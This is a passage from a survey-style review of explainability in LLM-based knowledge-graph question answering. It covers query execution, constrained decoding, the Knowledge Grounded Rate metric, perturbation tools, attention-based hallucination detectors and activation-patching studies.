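*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a system that lets people correct a query in ordinary language. In one example, a user asks which authors "graphclust" has. The model writes a query that looks for a publication of that name, and the database returns nothing. The user replies that graphclust is a software package. The model's misreading is visible in one word of the query, which it changes to look for software instead, and the database then returns the name Tabea Rebafka.

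The query shows that the model took graphclust for a publication, but not why, which is harder to explain. A slightly different question might have led to a different query. Still, a reader can often do without that explanation. If the database's result is the final answer, the network's internal computation can affect the answer only through the query. Anyone with the query and the graph can run the query again and work out how an edit to the graph would change the result.

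This reply works well for explaining a single answer. But to predict how the system will handle future questions, someone has to predict its queries, and past queries are only a rough guide.

The reply also holds only if the reader understands the query. Pusch and colleagues use the model to explain each query in plain language, but that brings back an opaque step. In the graphclust example, the explanation correctly described the first query as sensible, but the query answered a question the user hadn't asked. To test such explanations, the researchers wrote 90 queries about films and deliberately put faults in some. The faults range from obvious ones, such as a relation called "EATS" between an actor and a film, to subtler ones, such as a reversed relation or a condition that a film came out both before and after 2020. A reader who relies on the explanation alone will miss any fault that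 the model misses.

### How often the query works

Current models still make many mistakes when they translate questions into queries. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in translating questions into SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs such as Wikidata. Their own system, which uses GPT-5.2, won with an F1 of 0.72 on 50 English questions about DBpedia, a large public graph, and 0.85 on 50 about a small, undocumented company graph. The runner-up scored 0.61 and 0.64, and no other team got above 0.33 on DBpedia. The winning system had help from prompts that drew on example questions and their queries, including the previous year's test questions.

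Accuracy depends on both the size of the model and the labelling of the graph. In *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026), accuracy on one small specialist graph rose from 24% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 100% with a 27-billion-parameter one. Removing comments and labels from the graph's description lowered the best score to 81%. With shorter descriptions, accuracy was 62% when the names of relations were kept and 19% when there were no meaningful names. So the translation depends on what the model has learned about words, and nobody can read that part of the process.

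*KGVoyager* (2026) analyses 156 cases in which an agent that writes SPARQL scored zero in all three attempts. In 36% of them, the failure was easy to notice because the agent produced no usable query or the query didn't run. In 19% the agent picked the wrong entity, class or relation, and in 13% it combined the right ones incorrectly. A reader could spot these last two kinds of error in the query, but the database would run it without reporting an error and may return a believable answer.

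Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that even an empty result is ambiguous. Marie Curie had two daughters, so a query for her sons should return nothing. But a query can also return nothing because it uses the wrong relation or because the graph lacks the fact.

In *KG2Code*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these failures by having the model write Python, which is far more common than SPARQL in training data. Their system turns a subgraph of about 100 triples into a Python object, and the model writes a program to search it. To find how many screenwriters of the film *Two Mafiosi Against Goldfinger* died in Rome, for example, the program lists the screenwriters, keeps those who died in Rome and counts them.

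As it writes the program, the model also adds comments that give the result it expects at each step. Wu and colleagues call the result of running the program a "hard answer". If the program fails, the system falls back on a "soft answer", which it takes from the last comment. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions about Wikidata:

| Source of the answer | No answer, WikiWebQuestions | F1, WikiWebQuestions | No answer, LC-QuAD 2.0 | F1, LC-QuAD 2.0 |
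|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL query, with fine-tuning | 28.7% | 50.9 | 61.8% | 22.1 |
| Program only | 10.3% | 73.8 | 17.6% | 68.6 |
| Comment only | 1.8% | 75.3 | 2.4% | 76.1 |
| Program, or comment if the program fails | 1.5% | 78.3 | 1.7% | 79.3 |

When the program ran, its answers were substantially better than the comments, and it was less likely to miss answers to questions that had several. But it failed often enough that accepting only computed answers lowered F1 by 4.5 points on one set and 10.7 on the other, compared with the combined system. The combined system does better by mixing computed answers with the model's own guesses, so users need a label showing whether each answer was computed or guessed.

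The table probably exaggerates Python's advantage over SPARQL. Wu and colleagues built each subgraph around the triples in the reference query, so the Python program was given the relevant facts, while the SPARQL system had to find the right entities and relations in the whole graph.

### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding works at the point where the model picks its next token. A program stores the permitted triples as a tree of tokens and blocks any token that doesn't continue one of them:

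new score(token) = the model's score if the token continues a permitted triple, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ gives the token a probability of zero. In *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model can write a triple only if it is in the graph and includes an entity from the question or an earlier triple. Once the model has written "Marie Curie, born in", the only possible continuation is "Warsaw". The program lifts the restriction after each triple so that the model can comment on it, and also for the final answer.

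The design guarantees that the triples exist and connect, but it doesn't show why the model chose "born in" over "field of work", or how it got from the triples to the answer. In tests with three open models, between 11% and 20% of the triples broke the rules without the restriction, and none did with it. With the restriction on, the triples' F1 against the reference chain was still only 69 to 80 out of 100, so the models often wrote real triples that weren't the ones needed to answer the question. The restriction raised answer accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

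Li and colleagues removed questions whose answers weren't in the graph, partly because they had found that the models answered such questions from their own knowledge. The restriction couldn't prevent this because it doesn't apply to the answer.

Graph-constrained Reasoning applies the same idea to whole paths, and shows more directly that a model can give a correct answer with a path that doesn't exist in the graph. When Luo and colleagues removed the restriction in tests on CWQ, answer accuracy barely changed, but the share of correct answers whose path existed in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. On WebQSP, accuracy fell too, so the restriction did help the model find answers there.

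In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the restriction, it wrote that he was born in Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the path clearly didn't lead to the answer. With the restriction, it wrote that he was born in Mobile and gave the same answer. The reader now has good evidence that the answer is right. But the model may still have answered from memory, and the reader can no longer see the contradiction that would have revealed this.

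When Luo and colleagues removed the second, unrestricted model that writes the final answer, F1 on CWQ fell from 60.9 to 39.4. Much of the system's accuracy therefore depends on a step that the restriction doesn't cover. The system also indexes only paths of up to two hops, although some CWQ questions need up to four.

A developer can instead restrict which queries the model can write. In *GraphRAFT* (Clemedtson and Shi, 2025), a program lists the possible queries around the entities in a question and blocks any token that doesn't continue one of them. One question mentions "X-linked ichthyosis", which the graph stores as "X-linked ichthyosis syndrome". The model would have ended the name after "ichthyosis" and matched nothing, but the program forced it to continue.

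Every query therefore runs, but it can only take the forms on the list, and it may still be the wrong query for the question. The database returns a small subgraph, and a second language model reads it and picks the answers. A reader can rerun the query to see what the second model had to choose from, but can't see why it chose those answers.

### Putting triples into sentences

The system in *Interpretable Question Answering with Knowledge Graphs* (Aneja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) looks for entities that resemble the question and collects the triples attached to them. A small paraphrasing model, rather than a large language model, turns the triples into sentences, and a ranking model selects the five most relevant. For the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", the system might turn (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) into "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw."

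A reader can compare each sentence with its triple and catch any distortion. The choice of triples is harder to check, because it depends largely on similarities between vectors, and the ranking model is also a neural network. The system has no step for following a path, so for the two-hop question about Curie's country of birth it could at best return the two facts, and the reader would have to combine them.

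Its accuracy is hard to judge. On CRAG, a standard test for RAG systems, one language model marked 71.9% of the questions as correctly answered and another marked 54.4%. Both were told to be "generous", and an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the top five. More importantly, Aneja and colleagues built the graph from the test's own questions and answers. The results therefore show that the system can often find a fact known to be in its graph. They aren't comparable with the scores of systems that had to find answers in ordinary documents.

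A graph is also a weaker check on a model if a model wrote it. In *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a program works out whether changing one thing will make another more or less likely. If A increases B and B decreases C, the path counts as evidence that A decreases C. The program weighs all such paths by a fixed formula, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. But a language model proposed the edges and estimated each one's reliability, so the graph records that model's output. If the evidence from the graph is weak and the model gives a different answer, the model's answer is used.

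### American directors and Best Actor winners

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, describes CCoR, a system that combines an agent's search with query execution. CCoR builds a query one relation at a time and has the database run it. Its designers, Liu, Zhou and Wang, illustrate it with the question of which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar.

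An agent that chooses among entities, as ToG does, can go wrong here in two ways. The graph lists 97 winners of the award. If the agent keeps only three of them, it will miss every director who worked only with the other 94. It may then decide from memory which of the remaining directors are American, and could wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. CCoR proceeds differently:

1. **The main chain finds candidates.** Starting from the award, a program lists the relations available at each step, and the model keeps the three most promising. It can return to one of the others if a chain turns out badly. Here it settles on "award winner" followed by "worked with". A query for this chain returns all the directors whom the graph connects to a winner, including Steven Spielberg and Hooper.
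2. **The constraint chain filters them.** The model recognizes that the question contains another condition and rewrites it as "Among all directors, who is from America?" It then builds a second chain, from the directors through their nationality to America.
3. **The database applies both chains.** A single query returns only the directors who satisfy both. This removes Hooper because of his recorded nationality, whatever the model believes about him.

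CCoR has two fallbacks. If the model can't build a working constraint chain, it receives the list of candidates and picks out the Americans from memory. If the main chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory.

When neither fallback is needed, a reader can check every step from the query to the answer, but can't see why the model selected those relations or treated the chain as complete. A mistake in either choice can produce a valid query for the wrong question.

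Another example shows what execution adds. The question is which team Nate Robinson played for that has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". ToG made 32 calls to the model and answered "University of Washington", which isn't a team. CCoR made six calls, found eight teams he had played for, and kept the one that the graph links to the song, the Washington Huskies football team. Robinson is better known for basketball, which he also played for the university, and the song belongs to the university as a whole. The answer therefore depends on how the graph records the song, but a reader can see this from the query.

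### The Knowledge Grounded Rate

Liu, Zhou and Wang also introduced a measure of how much a system's answers depend on the graph, the Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR). Each answer gets a weight according to how the system produced it:

- 1 if it came entirely from operations on the graph
- 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results and the model used its own knowledge to finish
- 0 if it came from the model's memory alone

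KGR is the average weight over all questions, written as a percentage. Faithful-F1 is KGR multiplied by F1. The table shows the results on CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini. Plan-on-Graph is an agent similar to ToG that also plans its search and corrects itself.

| System | F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ToG | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
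| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

CCoR's F1 is almost 16 points higher than Plan-on-Graph's, and it made about 10 calls per question, compared with 19 to 20 for the other two agents. But its KGR shows that the model's memory still contributed to many answers. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, switching to the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised KGR from 61.9 to 77.3, meaning that answers relied on the graph more often, but they were only slightly more accurate, with F1 rising from 62.3 to 65.1.

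KGR is useful for separating answers that would look identical to a user, but it only records which stage of the system produced each answer. A wrong query that runs without a fallback gets the full score. The weight of 0.5 is also a convention. It scores filtering a good list of candidates as halfway between a database query and a guess, whether the model removed one name or fifty.

KGR comes from the same team as CCoR, the winning system, and its categories match CCoR's stages. This affects the test of each component's contribution. Removing the constraint chain lowered KGR from 69.1 to 49.8, but much of that drop follows from how KGR is defined, because answers that had earned a weight of 1 now went through the memory-based filter and earned 0.5. The accompanying fall in F1, from 57.8 to 52.0, is better evidence that filtering by query works.

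The categories are harder to apply to other systems. ToG's model writes the final answer itself, so under a strict reading it would score at most 0.5 per question and have a KGR of at most 50. Its KGR on WebQSP was 56.5, so Liu, Zhou and Wang must have counted some of its answers as coming entirely from the graph.

Another problem with Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages. Suppose a system answers half its questions from the graph, all incorrectly, and the other half from memory, all correctly. Its F1 and KGR would both be 50 and its Faithful-F1 would be 25, although no answer was both correct and grounded in the graph. Multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would give zero.

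Neither measure tests what caused the model's choices. A model that already remembers an answer might favour relations that lead to it, and the resulting query would still get a weight of 1. KGR can also underestimate how much an answer depends on the graph. In Canedo's experiment, answers that models wrote themselves still depended heavily on the triples in the prompt. KGR cannot detect this dependence because it never changes the graph to see whether the answer changes.

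## What do perturbation tools and measurements inside the model reveal?

Perturbation tools can show which parts of a graph an answer depended on, and measurements inside the model can help predict which answers are wrong. Neither has yet shown how a model gets from a set of triples to an answer. The tools compare the model's outputs without examining its computation. The measurements are of the computation itself, but those made on triples mostly show correlations. Researchers have rarely altered a model's internal state while it reads triples to see the effect.

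### Removing triples and fitting a simple model

KG-SMILE is a tool that shades each part of a graph according to how strongly it seems to influence an answer. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, describe a procedure that needs no access to the model's weights:

1. The system answers a question using the whole graph.
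2. The tool removes triples at random and has the system answer again. It does this 20 times.
3. It turns the answers into vectors and measures how close each new answer is to the original.
4. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts this closeness from the triples that remained.

In simplified form, the linear model is:

closeness = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the first triple is present and 0 if it is missing, and b₁ is the influence the tool assigns to that triple. If the system stops answering "Poland" whenever (Warsaw, located in, Poland) is missing, that triple gets a large value. The triple about Curie's field of work should get a value near zero. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple, readable stand-in for the system.

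Adding up separate influences works poorly when facts are redundant, because the answer may change only when every route to it is removed. Comparing answers by their vectors is also crude, since "She was born in Poland" and "She was born in Austria" may have very similar vectors.

The team tested KG-SMILE with GPT-3.5-turbo on ten questions about a diabetes-related part of PrimeKG. Their "fidelity" score measures how well the surrogate fits the closeness values, so it tests the surrogate and not the language model. The fit was essentially perfect, and with ordinary linear regression the errors were no larger than a computer's rounding errors. This is a warning sign because a linear model can fit that exactly when it has at least as many adjustable numbers as data points, and it would then fit random data equally well.

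Their "faithfulness" score doesn't test the model's reasoning either. They first compared the entities that the tool highlighted with those that should matter. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.878 when the model always picked the most probable token and 0.744 when it picked more randomly. They then measured how closely these scores correlated with GPT-3.5-turbo's published accuracy on benchmarks, and called that correlation faithfulness. But if the model had relied on an irrelevant entity, a faithful explanation would highlight that entity and score lower. The paper also reports the correlations inconsistently, giving 0.933 and 0.070 for the two settings in the text but 0.976 and 0.846 in a table.

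Another test added one triple to the graph and checked whether the highlights stayed the same. At the less random setting, they were identical for nine of the ten questions but overlapped by only 0.10 for the other. That question asked what insulin-like growth factor receptor binding is associated with. The new triple linked it to type 1 diabetes, which added another answer, so the explanation arguably should have changed.

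The perturbations are better evidence than these scores. If removing a triple reliably changes the answer, and rerunning the system on the unaltered graph doesn't, the system depended on that triple.

### Removing one piece of a path

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) finds the shortest path between the entities in a medical question and rewrites it as a short paragraph, which guides a search for documents and gives the model context. It then removes one entity, relation or whole triple from the path and checks, without a surrogate, whether the model picks a different multiple-choice option.

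A language model extracted the graph's roughly 53,000 entities and 133,000 relations from medical articles. On 128 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on medical entrance exams, removing a triple had the most effect in 57 cases, removing an entity in 41 and removing a relation in 30. On 37 questions from MMLU, a broader test, the counts were 23, 6 and 8. These counts only compare the kinds of removal with one another. They don't show how often a removal changed the answer, so we can't infer from them how much the system depended on its paths. Balanos and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful but don't report a faithfulness score.

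In the worked example, a baby has no kidneys, which led to too little amniotic fluid and then to underdeveloped lungs. The question is what to call such a pattern. The medical term is a "sequence", because each defect leads to the next, but the system answered "an association". Its path linked the lung defect to the lack of fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension. The answer changed to "a sequence" when the tool removed that condition from the path, or removed only the relation between that condition and the lack of fluid. But when the tool removed the whole triple containing that relation, the answer was again "an association".

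So the path influenced the answer, apparently for the worse. But the loss of a fact can't fully explain the change, because removing the whole triple also removed that fact. Removing only an entity or a relation leaves a broken path, such as "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for", and the broken text itself may have affected the answer.

The tool shows the user a message that persistent pulmonary hypertension is "the most important condition for answering the question". A user could easily take this as support for the answer, but the model answered correctly when that condition was missing.

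### What the graph adds to these tests

Researchers can also perturb text, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates in retrieved passages. RAG-Ex, an earlier tool, removes small pieces of text from the prompt. When Balanos and colleagues ran it with pieces of five tokens, it needed 61 to 65 calls to the model per question, compared with 19 or 20 for KGRAG-Ex. A path takes fewer calls to test because it has fewer pieces, but removing whole sentences from the text would also have reduced the number of calls. Balanos and colleagues didn't check which tool better identified what the answer depended on.

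The graph mainly helps by dividing the material into meaningful units, whereas a run of five tokens may cut a name in half. Entities can also have labels, which let Balanos and colleagues look for patterns across questions. In their tests, removals that changed the answer most often involved diseases, symptoms and body parts.

A graph would also make it easy to replace a fact with a false one, such as Warsaw with Vienna. Both tools mainly delete facts instead, and Abbas and colleagues found that deletion is a weak guide to where a claim came from. Balanos and colleagues leave adding false entities and reversing relations to future work. In their system, removing a fact can also change which documents the search finds, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model used the missing fact directly.

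### Asking a model to assume it was wrong

Another use of perturbation is to estimate how far to trust an answer. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, present Ca2KG, a calibration method for graph-augmented models that they describe as causal. It doesn't change the graph or the retrieved paths, however. It changes the prompt, and collects three answers:

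- one from an ordinary prompt;
- one after telling the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor;
- one after telling it to assume that it had misused the facts.

A final prompt groups matching answers and gives each a share of the votes. The method then scores each answer:

score = average share × (1 − variation in the share across the three prompts)

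The final prompt requires the shares to be the same for all three, so the variation should always be zero. The score is then just the share of votes, and an answer that appears twice gets about 67%.

With GPT-3.5 on one-hop questions from MetaQA, a dataset about films, a basic graph system had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.433 and an accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 0.067 and 87.6% for Ca2KG. But a version of Ca2KG without either of the "assume you were wrong" prompts already had a gap of 0.134 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than these prompts, perhaps the wording of the ordinary prompt.

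Asking again may be a practical way to find doubtful answers, but it doesn't show whether an answer depended on the graph, since a model could give the same answer from memory all three times.

### Context and memory inside the model

To see whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, researchers have tried to measure the two separately inside the network. Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately and seems to store many of the facts learned in training. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, used this division to study responses that contradict or go beyond a correct source. They defined two scores:

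- **The External Context Score** takes the 10% of source tokens that an attention head attends to most, and compares their average vector with the vector of the token the model is writing.
- **The Parametric Knowledge Score** estimates the model's next-word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer, and measures how much the layer changed them.

In tests of Llama 2 (7B) on text passages, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores when the model hallucinated. On the Vienna graph, attention heads would carry "Austria" from the triples, while the later feed-forward layers might raise the probability of "Poland".

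Sun and colleagues then added noise to the heads that copy information from the source, and amplified the later feed-forward layers associated with hallucination. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the network. When they instead strengthened the copying heads and weakened those feed-forward layers, GPT-4o rated the responses somewhat more truthful.

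This is evidence that these components influence whether a response follows its source. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model more often lost information after the heads had picked it up than failed to attend to it. But they acknowledge that the split between context and memory is approximate. For example, a feed-forward layer may change the next word for grammatical reasons without recalling any fact. Their experiments also used text, and a model may process a list of triples differently.

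### Attention to the right triples

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) applied similar ideas to triples. They gave Llama 2 (7B) 5,000 one-hop questions from MetaQA, each with up to 20 triples that included the path to the correct answer, so failed retrieval couldn't explain the model's mistakes.

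Their Path Reliance Degree (PRD) measures how much attention the model pays to the path while it writes its answer:

PRD = attention to the shortest-path triples − attention to all other tokens

They average this over every layer, attention head and answer token. PRD runs from −1 to 1. If the two groups together receive all the attention, a PRD of 0.5 means that 75% of it went to the path.

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) concerns the model's internal vectors. For each answer token, Li and colleagues take a vector from near the end of the network and compare it with vectors for the triples on or next to the path:

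SAS = average, over the answer tokens, of the highest cosine similarity with any of these triples

An answer with a high SAS has an internal state that resembles one of the supplied facts.

Wrong answers had slightly higher PRD on average and noticeably lower SAS. Li and colleagues interpret high PRD as a sign of a shortcut, in which the model relies too heavily on the path and too little on the surrounding facts. They divided the answers at the median of each measure to examine the two together. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, a follow-up by the same team (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), did the same with two-hop questions.

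| Attention to the path (PRD) | Similarity to the triples (SAS) | Wrong answers, one hop | Wrong answers, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

On two-hop questions, heavier attention to the right path was associated with many more wrong answers, whether SAS was high or low. The one-hop results were mixed. When SAS was low, heavier attention was associated with about half as many wrong answers. The high- and low-attention groups also differed little in how much attention they gave the path, at about 88% and 85%.

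Attention to the right triple doesn't seem to be a shortcut on a one-hop question. For example, the triple (Conspiracy, release year, 2001) is enough to answer when the film *Conspiracy* came out, without any surrounding facts.

The result may partly reflect how many triples are on the path. PRD adds up attention without adjusting for path length, so a question with several correct answers, and therefore several paths, can have a higher PRD even if the model spreads its attention evenly. Such questions may also be harder, which would link high PRD to wrong answers even if the attention didn't cause the mistakes.

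SAS tracked correctness better, but the correlation on one-hop questions was only 0.15. Li and colleagues interpret a low SAS as a sign that the feed-forward layers have reverted to memory. However, the vector they use combines the effects of attention heads and feed-forward layers throughout the network, so a low score doesn't show which is responsible.

The first paper was limited to one-hop film questions and models with 7 billion parameters. In the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues add harder questions, tables and newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. They again find that wrong answers come with higher attention to the path, which they now call Structural Shortcut Reliance, and lower SAS. They acknowledge that their analysis is still observational and that intervention studies could clarify what is happening.

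### Using these signals to detect errors

Li and colleagues also trained a program to detect wrong answers from these measurements. In the 2025 paper, the program scored 0.657 for Llama 2 using PRD and SAS, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding surface features of the answer, such as its length and the number of commas, raised the score to 0.833. The 2026 paper reports the same 0.833 for the two internal measures alone and doesn't mention the surface features, so that figure probably includes them.

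A more basic obstacle to using the detector is that Li and colleagues find the shortest path by starting from the correct answer. Their measures are therefore suited to studying mistakes after the fact, but nobody could calculate them in this form when the answer is unknown.

The LUCID detector avoids this by using the whole retrieved subgraph. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, had people label answers from three graph systems, including ToG. On average, 29.65% of the answers contained a statement that conflicted with the facts or the retrieved triples. In one case, the triples showed that PLS Inc sponsored MarketMakers, a business conference. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event PLS Inc sponsored, explaining that it sounded like a business event.

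LUCID records how much each attention head attends to every entity and relation, then passes these numbers to a graph neural network that predicts whether the answer contains an error. With ToG, it scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on three question sets, a little better than ReDeEP on each. When Zhu and colleagues replaced attention with a measure based on the model's internal vectors, LUCID did only slightly better than it did with random numbers.

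This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues, who found internal vectors more informative than attention. But LUCID keeps the attention from each head separate, while PRD averages all of it into one number. LUCID does average its internal-vector measure, which may discard much of the useful information. So the two studies don't show which kind of signal is better in general.

A detector can be useful without explaining why a model makes mistakes. In one test, Zhu and colleagues used a small model for most questions and a much larger one for those LUCID flagged. This cut costs by about 55% compared with using the larger model throughout, with only slightly lower accuracy. But an attention pattern can predict a mistake without causing it, just as the attention weights in graph encoders could highlight a path that the answer didn't depend on.

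### Intervening while a model reads triples

Very few studies change a model's activations while it answers from factual triples, although several studies from 2026 come close to this.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) switches off selected attention heads in Llama 3.1 (8B) as it completes facts such as the capital of China. The prompt first states that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, which may draw the model towards answering "Tokyo" instead of "Beijing". This supplied fact has the form of a triple but is irrelevant to the answer, so the experiment studies how a distracting fact interferes with recall, not how a model uses a relevant one.

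*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies activation patching to sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. Given "the linguist will see the student", the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". Copying activations from another sentence had the most effect at the subject in early layers and at the final word in later layers. This suggests how information about who did what moves through the network, but the sentences state no real-world facts and the task requires no multi-hop reasoning.

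In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), the model does use a graph, which it must infer from a long prompt. The graph is a simple arrangement, such as a grid or a ring, and its edges don't represent facts. Replacing activations at the last token changed which neighbours the model predicted. Adding a single "grid" direction to the activations in a ring prompt produced about 45% of the full change, while random directions had almost no effect. So models can build an internal representation of a graph that influences their predictions, at least for simple arrangements.

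Van Dort and Heuss also patched activations while a model processed a fact about Uganda's capital, but they traced what determined whether the model cited a source rather than what produced its answer.

A direct test could use two versions of the Curie prompt, both containing (Warsaw, located in, Poland) and (Vienna, located in, Austria), but one giving her birthplace as Warsaw and the other as Vienna. While running the model on the Warsaw prompt, researchers would replace the activations for her birthplace with those from the Vienna run. If the answer changed from "Poland" to "Austria", the model must have used the first hop to choose the second. If it stayed "Poland", the model might have been relying on memory, or the researchers might have patched the wrong layers. Repeating the test with obscure or invented people would help distinguish between these two explanations.

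### Graphs of a model's computation

Some interpretability research also produces graphs, but they describe a model instead of the world. In an attribution graph, the nodes are mostly features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers interpret as concepts. The edges estimate how much one feature contributed to another for a particular prompt. An edge from Warsaw to Poland in a knowledge graph means that the city is in the country. In an attribution graph, it would mean that activity representing Warsaw contributed to activity representing Poland, so either edge could exist without the other.

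Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that a model asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located first activated features for Dallas being in Texas, and then for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is evidence of two-hop reasoning inside the model, and the experiment involved no knowledge graph.

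Other graphs of this kind use larger components as nodes. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon, 2026) turns the results of activation patching into graphs whose edges represent estimated influences between parts of a model. Specific edges were more useful for classification than the graph's overall shape. But the original patching results and surface clues in the prompts were also strong predictors, so the paper treats the graphs as a compressed form of the measurements and cautions against reading them as proof of a general circuit.

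*Unveiling LLMs* (2024) comes closer to the format of a knowledge graph. It decodes a model's internal vectors into factual statements and uses a "dynamic knowledge graph" to show how these change from layer to layer. The graph records what researchers found inside the model and does not supply facts for the model to use. If the method decoded (Marie Curie, born in, Vienna), the triple could accurately describe the model's internal state even though Curie was not born there. Researchers would still need to alter that state to find out whether the model's answer depended on it.
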